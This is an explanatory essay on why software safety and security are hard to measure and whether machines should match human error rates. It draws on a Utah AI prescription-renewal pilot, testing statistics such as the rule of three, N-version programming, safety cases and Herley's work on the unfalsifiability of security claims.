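# Why safety and security resist precise testing, and whether society will accept human-level error rates from machines

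## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

Engineers can measure a program's speed and its accuracy on a test, but they have no comparably direct way to measure how safe it is or how well it would withstand an attack. This was already true of ordinary software decades before modern AI. The problem matters more as machines take over jobs such as driving and medicine, where mistakes injure people and somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. One proposal is to hold machines only to the standard society already applies to people. A common objection is that people won't accept this, because they forgive a doctor or a driver more readily than they forgive a machine.

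Prescription renewal in Utah is a small case that illustrates most of the problem. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how, since January 2026, residents have been able to renew about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, through an AI service called Doctronic that charges $4. The state waived some of its rules for the trial. Under the pilot's design, Doctronic's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the software handles renewals alone and refers a request to a clinician only when its own rules require it.

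Suppose the software makes harmful mistakes as often as the doctor it replaces, say in one of every 1,000 renewals (an invented figure). Could anyone verify that, and would anyone accept it?

Verifying it would be difficult. From January through September the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The company reports no adverse events. But at one harmful mistake per 1,000 renewals, a run of 600 would more likely than not contain none, and a program twice as dangerous as the doctor would still have about a 30% chance of a clean record. The company's other evidence is how often its doctors agree with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that they agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew over the first five months, and the company has also cited 97%. Neither number is an error rate,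 because the AI may be right when a doctor disagrees with it, and both may be wrong when they agree. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how often the doctors themselves make mistakes, which is the rate the software is supposed to match.

Reaction to the program has been mixed. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The board's head also complained that members had learned of the program from the news and had no say in it, an objection more about authority than error rates. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet rigorous standards akin to those for human doctors. The state promises much the same in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's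 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which refers to maintaining the safety and quality that patients expect. By October, two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the state's expanding set of AI pilots, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

### The terms

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by accidents, faults or ordinary use. A kettle that switches itself off before it boils dry is safer than one that does not. *Security* is the ability to withstand deliberate attempts to cause a failure, such as a thief trying to break a bicycle lock. *Reliability* is the probability that a system does what it should for a stated time under stated conditions. A car that starts every cold morning is reliable in that respect, even if its brakes are unsafe.

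A *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the *exposure*, the amount of use over which they happened. A printer that has jammed three times is bad if it has printed 100 pages and very good if it has printed 100,000. Exposure is measured in pages for a printer, but it might be miles or hours for a car, and it would be decisions for a refill service. A *human baseline* is the measured error rate of people doing the same task under comparable conditions. To compare a sorting machine with postal workers, someone would have to count how often the workers put a letter in the wrong sack when sorting the same kind of mail the machine will get.

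Estimates of the human baseline differ, even for road deaths. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, put it at one death per million hours of driving. They assumed an average speed of 30 miles per hour, which makes this one death per 30 million miles. The forum post *Humans are very reliable agents* gives the more familiar US figure of around one per 100 million miles. The two rates differ by a factor of about three, so a self-driving car with a death rate between them would be safer than human drivers by the first estimate and more dangerous by the second.

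Official definitions are close to the ones above. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, which defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Under the same standard, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". In both cases someone has to state the conditions, and a claim of safety covers only the conditions stated.

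Many writers on AI use "safety" and "security" more loosely. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, find that research communities define the terms inconsistently, and warn that a policymaker who understands "safety" in the narrow sense may write rules that don't cover attackers. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety problem and deliberate attacks as a security problem. They note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also includes malicious use under safety.

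A safe system can still be insecure, because safety concerns accidents and security concerns intentional harm. Lin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives well in normal conditions but that a hacker can take over remotely. They also give an example from communications, in which Alice sends Bob a message along with a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message. If noise on the line garbles the text, Bob's own calculation will almost certainly not match the checksum, and he knows to ask for the message again. The checksum protects well against accidents but not against Eve, who intercepts the message, changes it, computes a new checksum and sends both on. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Measuring how well the checksum detects noise would not show how well it protects against Eve.

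Qi and colleagues make the same point in terms of rates. A failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. If a prescription refill program goes wrong on one in a million ordinary combinations of answers, a patient who has found such a combination can type it in to get a drug they shouldn't have.

A system can be reliable without being safe. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for nearly 40 years, argued in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM that engineers keep confusing the two properties. In one of her examples, a gun fired in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe, but in a crowded mall the same gun is just as reliable and no longer safe. She also gives a real case, in which the Ariane 4's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but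 its reuse in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

Leveson also reports that she has studied hundreds of software-related accidents and never found one in which the requirements were safe and complete but the programmers implemented them wrongly. This is one expert's experience, not a random sample, but the Utah case carries the same risk. If the renewal rules omit a dangerous combination of drugs, a program that follows them perfectly will renew that combination every time.

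Engineers can also build a safe system out of unreliable parts. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, borrows an example from Leveson about a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A thin-walled tank with a valve that releases gas in time is safer. The chapter recommends treating every machine-learned model like the thin wall, as a part that will sometimes fail, and focusing on what happens when it does.

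### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument has five steps.

1. Safety and security are hard to measure even in conventional software.
2. AI makes them harder to measure.
3. Perfect safety is unattainable, so anyone who uses such a system must accept some error rate.
4. The error rate of the average person doing the same task is one candidate.
5. Society may demand fewer errors from the machine than that.

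The claims about measurement are technical. Leveson's column argues that testing cannot validate acceptable safety in conventional software, because a test can at best show that a program meets its requirements, not that the requirements are good. Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that security has always been hard to measure, "even in traditional software", and that a model that does well on security tasks is not necessarily secure.

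Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, supports the claim that AI is harder still by comparing it with commercial aviation in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory. Aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, so 99.99999% of flights avoid one, a level engineers call seven "nines". Deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, and Barak expects AI to have far less time. He also argues that AI safety is harder to measure. An airline can track whether each plane landed safely, but a general-purpose AI has no such single outcome, because it can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, from helping someone do physical harm to spreading misinformation.

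The comparison is strongest for the general systems that Barak had in mind. A refill service or a self-driving car has outcomes that can be counted, so for narrow machines the claim that AI is harder to measure needs other support. Barak asks whether AI can reach the standard that dangerous uses require at all, and in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) he judged that models were getting better aligned as they grew more capable but remained far from that standard. He does not argue that the public will hold machines to a stricter standard than people. How to measure security was also unsettled that spring. Fortune (2026) listed the meaning of "secure" for an AI system among the basic questions on which the field had no agreement.

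The claim that perfect safety is unattainable is also technical, and it is the least controversial of the five. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by traffic, which can do nothing to guarantee that no other car will hit it. The second half of the step concludes that someone must therefore accept an error rate, but a society can still choose which one. If it refuses the machine, it accepts the familiar error rate of the people who do the job now.

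Choosing the average person as the standard is a moral or political decision, but applying it requires measuring how often people err. The textbook chapter *Safety* suggests a much stricter standard, under which we might accept a sidewalk delivery robot if its accidents are rare and happen "much less frequently" than those of human operators. One could also compare the machine with the best people in the job, or with whoever would otherwise be doing it.

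What society will demand of machines is an empirical question. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought it unlikely that people would tolerate deaths caused by machines, and proposed that a self-driving car would have to be 1,000 times safer than a human driver. They offered no survey to support this, but called the figure a reasonable assumption inspired by air bags and aviation standards.

Road crashes killed about 42,800 people in the United States in 2022. Suppose that one company's cars did half the driving and killed people at half the human rate. The company would prevent more than 10,000 deaths a year but be held responsible for more than 10,000 others. The families of those killed would know whom to sue, but nobody would know which people the cars had saved. Even if its cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, the company would still be held responsible for some 200 deaths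 a year. Human drivers cause deaths one at a time, and most people can imagine making the same mistake. That may be why a fallible person seems easier to forgive, and the difference may fade once machines are familiar, but both ideas are guesses until surveys and experiments test them.

Whether people would be right to demand more is again a moral question, and the answer need not match what they do. The public can drive a product off the market for poor reasons, and people who find a product convenient may not be persuaded by good reasons for strictness.

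The demand for more safety also makes safety harder to measure. The Mobileye team estimates that it would take over 30 million miles of driving to show that a self-driving car kills no more often than a human driver, and 30 billion to show that it is 1,000 times safer.

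## How much testing would show that software almost never fails?

Software can have a failure rate to measure over billions of miles, even though it does not wear out as brakes do and normally produces the same output for the same input. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that a program's faults stay the same but its inputs vary. Suppose a billing program miscalculates only for customers born on 29 February. It gets those customers wrong every time, but nobody can say when the next one will turn up, so over a year its failures look like random errors affecting about one in 1,461 customers.

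That rate depends on who the customers are. A hospital that used the program to bill for newborns would see no failures for years, and then the program would fail every time on one leap day. A program has a failure rate only relative to an *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use.

Some faults are so rare that testers have almost no chance of finding them. Littlewood cites a 1984 study of large IBM systems that found about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer would probably never see such a fault, but among 5,000 customers, one would hit it about once a year.

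### The rule of three

Suppose that a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs in its operational profile, and that testers draw inputs from that profile at random. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the program passes all n, how large could p still be? By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

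(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. The value 3/n is a *confidence bound*, the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the test results, at a stated level of confidence (here 95%). For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. A single failure during the tests raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

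Even if none of the AI's first 600 renewals in Utah caused harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful mistakes would be about one in 200, five times the one in 1,000 imagined for the doctor. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 harmless renewals.

A 95% bound means that a program whose failure rate is at or above the bound would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that 19 out of 20 programs that pass are better than the bound, because that share also depends on how good the programs were to begin with.

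For a machine that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours of operation rather than number of tests. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on λ of about 3/t.

The best-known target for such a machine comes from aviation, where engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure is based on an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. Dividing that allowance equally among 100 possible fatal failure conditions, the number assumed for a typical large aircraft, gives a limit of one in a billion hours for each.

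By the rule of three, software must run for 3 billion hours without a failure to show that it meets the target. One machine running continuously would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

Regulators know this. The aviation industry's 1992 software guidelines, which Littlewood quotes, set no numerical requirements because none of the methods examined for estimating the probability of software errors could be trusted at the required level. The guidelines recommend development practices instead. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, presents the methods in its current guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), as a supplement to engineering judgement.

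### A million years of testing

In their classic paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, argue that no feasible amount of testing can show that software is *ultrareliable*. They call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours.

They first treat the program as a black box, which means that testers feed it inputs and check its outputs without looking inside. A flight-control program might process 10 inputs a second, or 360,000 during a 10-hour mission. If it fails on each input with probability p, its chance of failing at least once during the mission is

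1 − (1 − p)^360,000

which for small p is about 360,000 × p. Butler and Finelli require this chance to be no more than one in a billion. The program can then make fewer than three mistakes in every quadrillion inputs.

Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10 copies running at once, the wait would be 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies it would still be 114 years.

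One copy takes longer here than the 340,000 years above because a one-in-a-billion risk over 10 hours is ten times stricter than the same risk over one hour. The figures here still understate the testing needed, because they are waiting times for a single failure. Butler and Finelli point out that a test that stops at one failure has a very large chance of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one. By the rule of three, one copy would have to run for about 3.4 million years without failing.

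Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies. Computing is much cheaper now, and a company that could simulate a million copies at once would cut the average wait to about 14 months. But its simulator would have to produce every kind of input as often as real flights do, including combinations nobody had thought of, and more computers don't help with that. The company would also need a way to check hundreds of trillions of outputs.

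Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. A program that receives one input a day has far fewer chances to fail than one that receives 10 a second, so it can meet the same target with a higher failure rate per input, and a higher rate takes fewer tests to check. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the 10-hour target falls to 31.7 years for a system with one input an hour, 1.32 years for one input a day and 16 days for one input a month. They add that an engineer can't slow down a flight-control system to make it easier to test, and that slow systems usually need more than a tenth of a second per input.

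The exception matters for protection systems, which act only in an emergency. Engineers count their failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. Littlewood calculates that about 46,000 demands without a failure would give 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers ran this kind of test on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

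### Learning from repairs

Developers can estimate a program's reliability from the failures of its earlier versions as well as from tests of the final one. Testers run the program until it fails, programmers fix the bug, and the cycle repeats. A *reliability growth model* then fits a curve to the failure rates, or to the times between failures, and extends it to predict how reliable the latest version is.

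Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. Program A1 failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed its sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate by a factor of about four. To meet the 10-hour target, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape for more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the data, which nobody could check.

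Littlewood found diminishing returns from testing in every data set that the Centre for Software Reliability in London had analysed. After 40 failures, one command-and-control system had needed 22 seconds of testing for each second of its estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it had needed 70. Common faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves the program less.

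### What a clean record predicts

An assessor needs Bayesian reasoning to work out how likely a program is to get through its next flight without failing, because the rule of three doesn't give that probability. Bayesian reasoning starts with a view of how plausible each failure rate is and updates that view as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini did this calculation in 1993 for an assessor with very little prior knowledge.

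In its simplest form, every failure rate λ starts out equally plausible. After t hours without failure, high rates have become less plausible, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed by now, and each rate gets a weight proportional to e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours, averaged over those weights, works out to

t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through another. It would need to have run for 99,000 hours without failing to have a 99% chance of surviving the next 1,000. It would need about a billion such hours to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in the next hour.

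An assessor who already has good reason to expect a low failure rate can claim more than this. But at ultra-high reliability, nearly all of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the testing.

### Several programs in place of one

Aircraft builders guard against broken hardware by fitting spare units, but spare copies of a program all contain the same bugs. In *N-version programming*, separate teams try to avoid shared bugs by writing N programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output.

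If the versions fail independently, voting makes failures much rarer. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in a million runs. A vote goes wrong only when at least two fail together, and the chance of that is about 3 × (one in a million)², or three in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers could establish the one-in-a-million rate for each version with a few million runs.

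Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and checked the answers against a program that had already been through several million tests.

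Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Butler and Finelli put the versions' average failure rate at 0.0007. At that rate, independent versions would have had less than one chance in a trillion of eight failing together even once in a million tests. Knight and Leveson's statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level.

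People who work separately still make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Littlewood describes a subtler cause of shared failures. Some inputs are harder than others, and this matters even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that every version fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent, when they would fail together on one input in a million.

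Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. Avoiding the problem by changing how the teams work would not be easy either. A later model by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggests that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

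Voting is still useful. Littlewood notes that the experiments agree that several versions are more reliable than one, but it is hard to know by how much in a particular case. Measuring how often versions fail together means waiting for joint failures, and in a good enough system those take as long to appear as the failures of a single ultrareliable program. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years, see no joint failure, assume the versions fail independently, and estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

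Cost used to be the other obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write code so cheaply. However, different versions can still fail on the same hard inputs.

### When old evidence stops counting

Many developers would like to rely on years of trouble-free use instead of testing. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider a company with logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. In principle, these logs support a failure rate below one in 20 million hours at 99% confidence. But according to Ladkin and Littlewood, that figure applies to a new product only if the product's inputs follow exactly the same distribution as those in the logs.

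Their example is software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The old logs contain no such combination, because nobody would count maintenance as ordinary use. If the new product occasionally produces it, the software will fail on those occasions, despite its perfect record. In general, if one input in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the old record, the record can't rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000.

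Conditions that affect whether a program fails may not look like inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe an assessment in which the developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A clean record is also only as reliable as the logging behind it, because the statistics assume that somebody noticed every failure.

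Changing the program causes the same problem as changing its surroundings. A repair may introduce a new fault, and the earlier record doesn't limit how bad that fault can be. Littlewood's conservative approach is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last change. Suppose 10,000 machines run a program that its maker updates every month. Each version accumulates about 7.3 million hours, so even if it never fails, the best bound it can reach is around one failure in 2.4 million hours, about 400 times the rate the aviation target allows.

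This may be too strict for a small edit. If engineers can prove that an edit affects only one input in 1,000, the old evidence still holds for the other 999. Without such a proof, they rely on their judgement that the edit did no harm.

### Ways around the limit

All these limits concern what anyone can show before a system enters service. Littlewood points out that some systems have achieved very high reliability in use, and that the safety records of recent airliners have borne out the claims engineers made in advance. The replies below are attempts to justify such claims before a system has a safety record.

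The targets are often less demanding than Butler and Finelli's, and the programs smaller. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, calculates in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that 4.61 million tests without a failure support, at 99% confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a million demands. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, including checking the results, so a 32-core machine would finish 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes. Some programs are small enough to test completely. One that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine could try them all within a day.

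Ashmore also argues that refusing to estimate a program's failure rate can lead engineers to fix the wrong part. Suppose that a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup fail together. C fails one time in 100,000 and the backup one time in 100. Engineers who give the program an absurdly low failure rate, because they have no real one, will conclude that C is the weak point. But if the program actually fails one time in 100, it and its backup fail together one time in 10,000, ten times as often as C. A rough estimate, good to a factor of ten, would be enough to see this. Ashmore concedes, however, that for software that runs in real time the requirement becomes 4.61 million hours, which is hardly plausible. Ashmore's reply therefore extends testing to failure rates of about one in a million demands, and to certainty for very small programs, but does not overturn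 Butler and Finelli's conclusion about flight control.

A formal proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input would leave nothing for testing to add on that point. Littlewood gave three reasons for caution in 2000: proofs can contain errors, the available tools could handle only fairly small programs, and the specification may be wrong. Better tools have since eased the first two problems, but they can't establish what the specification should have been.

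The third problem is the serious one in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check software against its safety requirements, even though the industry mostly uses code review and testing and rarely uses proof. They trace software failures in aircraft to the requirements themselves, as Leveson did from her own accident studies. Before the fatal 737 MAX crashes, the manufacturer had not dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

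Proof can still support a number when engineers apply it to a simple backup. Sizewell B had a main protection system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one behind it. Littlewood suggests asking how likely it is that the simple system is perfect, meaning that it can never fail. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is one chance in 100 that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood assumes the worst about an imperfect backup, namely that it fails every time the main system does. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect, both fail on at most one demand in a million:

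1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

This assumption is easier to believe than the one Knight and Leveson refuted, because it doesn't require two imperfect programs to fail on different inputs. It lets engineers combine two modest claims into one a hundred times stronger than testing of the main system could support, but they still have to justify the one chance in 100.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a more general way of using such beliefs. An assessor rarely knows enough to say how plausible every possible failure rate is, but may be willing to say something more limited, such as that the program has a 90% probability of having no faults at all. The method uses the most pessimistic result from all the detailed views consistent with that statement. With that 90% belief and 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case chance of failing the next test is about one in 25,000, compared with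 about one in 1,000 for an assessor who started with no view. By the same arithmetic, showing a one-in-a-billion risk of failure in the next hour takes about 39 million failure-free hours instead of a billion.

That is a large reduction, though 39 million hours is still about 4,500 years on one machine. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out such worst cases for the chance that software will keep running without failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for tests that are not independent, and finds that when the prior evidence is weak, a long run of successes can eventually make a conservative assessor less confident. One possible explanation is that a very long run without failures may mean either that the program is good or that the tests are so alike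 that each success just repeats the last.

The evidence usually includes test results, code analysis, development records and expert opinion. A *safety case* combines these into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case should give two separate judgements, how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An engineer might be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding a second, independently developed program probably makes a system a good deal safer but increases confidence much less, because nobody can say how much safer the system has become.

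Their preferred method is a stricter form of safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes it as an argument built mostly from deductive steps, in which the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one, along with a record of *defeaters*, the specific reasons for doubt. In a safety case for prescription renewals, one claim might be that the program checks for every dangerous combination of drugs. A defeater would be that some patients take medicines that don't appear in their records. Under these rules, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), every claim that rests on the doubtful one is unsupported, including the claim that the system is safe, until someone refutes the doubt or accepts it as a remaining risk.

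This is a good defence against wishful thinking, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the main danger in such work. But it can't raise doubts that nobody has thought of, and it adds no test hours. Sizewell B shows what careful judgement can do. The main protection software was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts weighed the evidence and agreed that it supported only one in 1,000. A second look at the safety of the whole plant found that this was enough, so they relaxed the requirement instead of overstating the software's reliability.

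The newest approach reduces the testing needed by proving part of the program correct. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor whose input is a number, usually a small one. Only about 0.6% of inputs are 50 or more, and the one suspicious piece of code runs only on those. An automated solver proves that the program handles every smaller number correctly. The suspicious code is too complicated for the solver, so the paper's tool tests it with inputs sampled only from that 0.6%, which makes each test about 176 times more informative.

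Under the rule of three, showing that a program fails no more than once in a billion runs takes 3 billion runs without a failure. If the solver can prove the program correct on all but one input in 1,000, 3 million failure-free runs on the remaining inputs are enough, or 3,000 if it can prove all but one in a million. An afternoon of testing would then be enough to show ultra-high reliability for programs that a solver can mostly handle.

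Those savings are calculated, however, and Ray and Thakkar's experiments were more modest. They tested 126 of 601 benchmark programs. The rest had features that the tool could not process, had no varying input, crashed or took too long. The combined method gave an exact failure rate for 59 of the 126, against 51 for a method that relied on proof alone. Plain sampling gave no exact answers, but its typical margin of error was smaller, at 0.0005 against 0.003. The benchmarks had no record of real use, so Ray and Thakkar assumed a distribution of inputs in which small numbers were common. Their guarantee holds only if that distribution is right, and someone who wanted the program to fail would not choose inputs from it at random.

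## Why can no test show that a system is secure?

An attacker chooses inputs on purpose, so the odds of hitting a fault by chance are a poor guide to how easily someone can exploit it. Suppose a programmer writing the program that controls an office door lock added a secret maintenance code, one of 2⁶⁴ possible numbers (about 18 billion billion), and forgot to remove it. Testers who tried a million numbers a second in random order, without repeats, would take about 290,000 years on average to find it, but someone who reads the program's source code may find it in an hour.

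The lock is extremely reliable in ordinary use. If staff mistyped their codes at random a billion times a day, a mistake would open the door about once in 50 million years, but a burglar who knows the number can open it every time.

More random testing would hardly help, because a burglar needs only one number that opens the door. After 3 billion random tests without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one in a billion on the share of numbers that open it, which still allows up to 18 billion such numbers.

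The burglar is an *adaptive attacker*, an opponent who studies the defence and chooses inputs to defeat it. Engineers in other fields rarely face one. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot describe the usual comparison with bridge-builders, who must allow for bad weather but not for new kinds of storm that appear because bridges have improved.

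Attackers also learn, which can change a system's failure rate overnight. OpenEMR is free medical records software that an estimated 100,000 providers use. In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 flaws in it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, set up decoy copies in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers targeted five of the flaws within 24 hours of their entry in the public register, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. The decoys went up only after publication, so they can't show whether anyone had used the flaws before. But a clinic that had run OpenEMR for years without trouble had little reason to expect the same in December.

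### Herley's argument

Herley (2016) argues on logical grounds in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can show that a system is secure, because a system that nobody has broken into yet could still be broken into tomorrow. A break-in, however, does show that a system was insecure. For example, a theft would confirm the claim that a thief will guess a certain six-character bank password, but ten years without a theft would not refute it, because the claim has no deadline.

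No evidence can refute a claim of the form "you must do this to be secure". To disprove that a secure password needs at least eight characters, for example, someone would have to show that a shorter password is secure, but nobody can observe that any password is secure. The same holds for any other defence.

Evidence can disprove the claim that a defence is *sufficient*, but not the claim that it is *necessary*. If someone says that a random 40-character password is enough to stop guessing, one correct guess proves them wrong. But the two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. Every long password that survives supports the claim that long passwords are enough, and it may also seem to support the claim that only long passwords are enough.

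Defences therefore accumulate, because a new attack, or even a plausible story about one, justifies adding a measure, but no observation justifies dropping one. Users, for example, have to choose long passwords, use a different one for every account, change them regularly and never write them down. Herley could not find an organisation that backed such rules with evidence of better outcomes. Together, the rules can become impossible to follow. A person with 100 accounts, each with its own random password about as hard to guess as eight or nine random letters, would have to memorise as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

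Evidence also doesn't show which measures matter most. For example, it doesn't show whether writing a password down is worse than leaving it unchanged for years. The rules against these habits rest on different assumptions about attackers, and people can only judge which sound more plausible. In a survey that Herley cites, 231 security experts differed widely on the importance of common advice.

Even the more modest claim that a measure *improves* security is hard to refute. If people who use the measure suffer fewer break-ins than people who don't, the claim has support. But if the two groups do equally well, its defenders can still explain the result away. They can say that the measure hasn't been needed yet, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. They can also say that attackers may have ignored the weakness it fixes because they had an easier way in.

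Rare attacks also cause a statistical problem. Suppose an attack hits one user in a million each year and a security measure halves the risk. Researchers would expect about five victims a year among 10 million people with the measure and about ten among 10 million without it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### Adding a deadline and a budget

Herley's argument applies to claims with no time limit, and adding a limit makes many of them testable. For example, Herley has used a six-character, lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. This refutes the claim that attackers guess every such password at that retailer within 15 years, but not the claim that they will eventually guess such passwords.

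Herley accepts this way out. A claim about a defence becomes testable if it states the conditions under which the defence should make a visible difference. For a medical records system, someone might claim that five skilled people with the source code, $50,000 and 30 days will not be able to read another patient's file. These details are part of a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. If such a team succeeds within those limits, the claim is false. Vague conditions make a claim untestable. If the claim is that "a sufficiently motivated attacker" will get in, its supporters can always say that the attackers who failed were not motivated enough.

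Such a claim covers only the conditions it states, not a sixth attacker, a larger budget or a new tool that comes out on day 31. Still, it offers more than many security claims do, and it may be enough for some threats. Herley points out that attackers must use resources to change their methods, so probabilities are useful in practice if the model realistically limits what attackers know and can spend. A bank that suffers thousands of small frauds a month can probably forecast next month's losses fairly well, but it can't forecast the losses from a single attempt by a foreign intelligence service in the same way.

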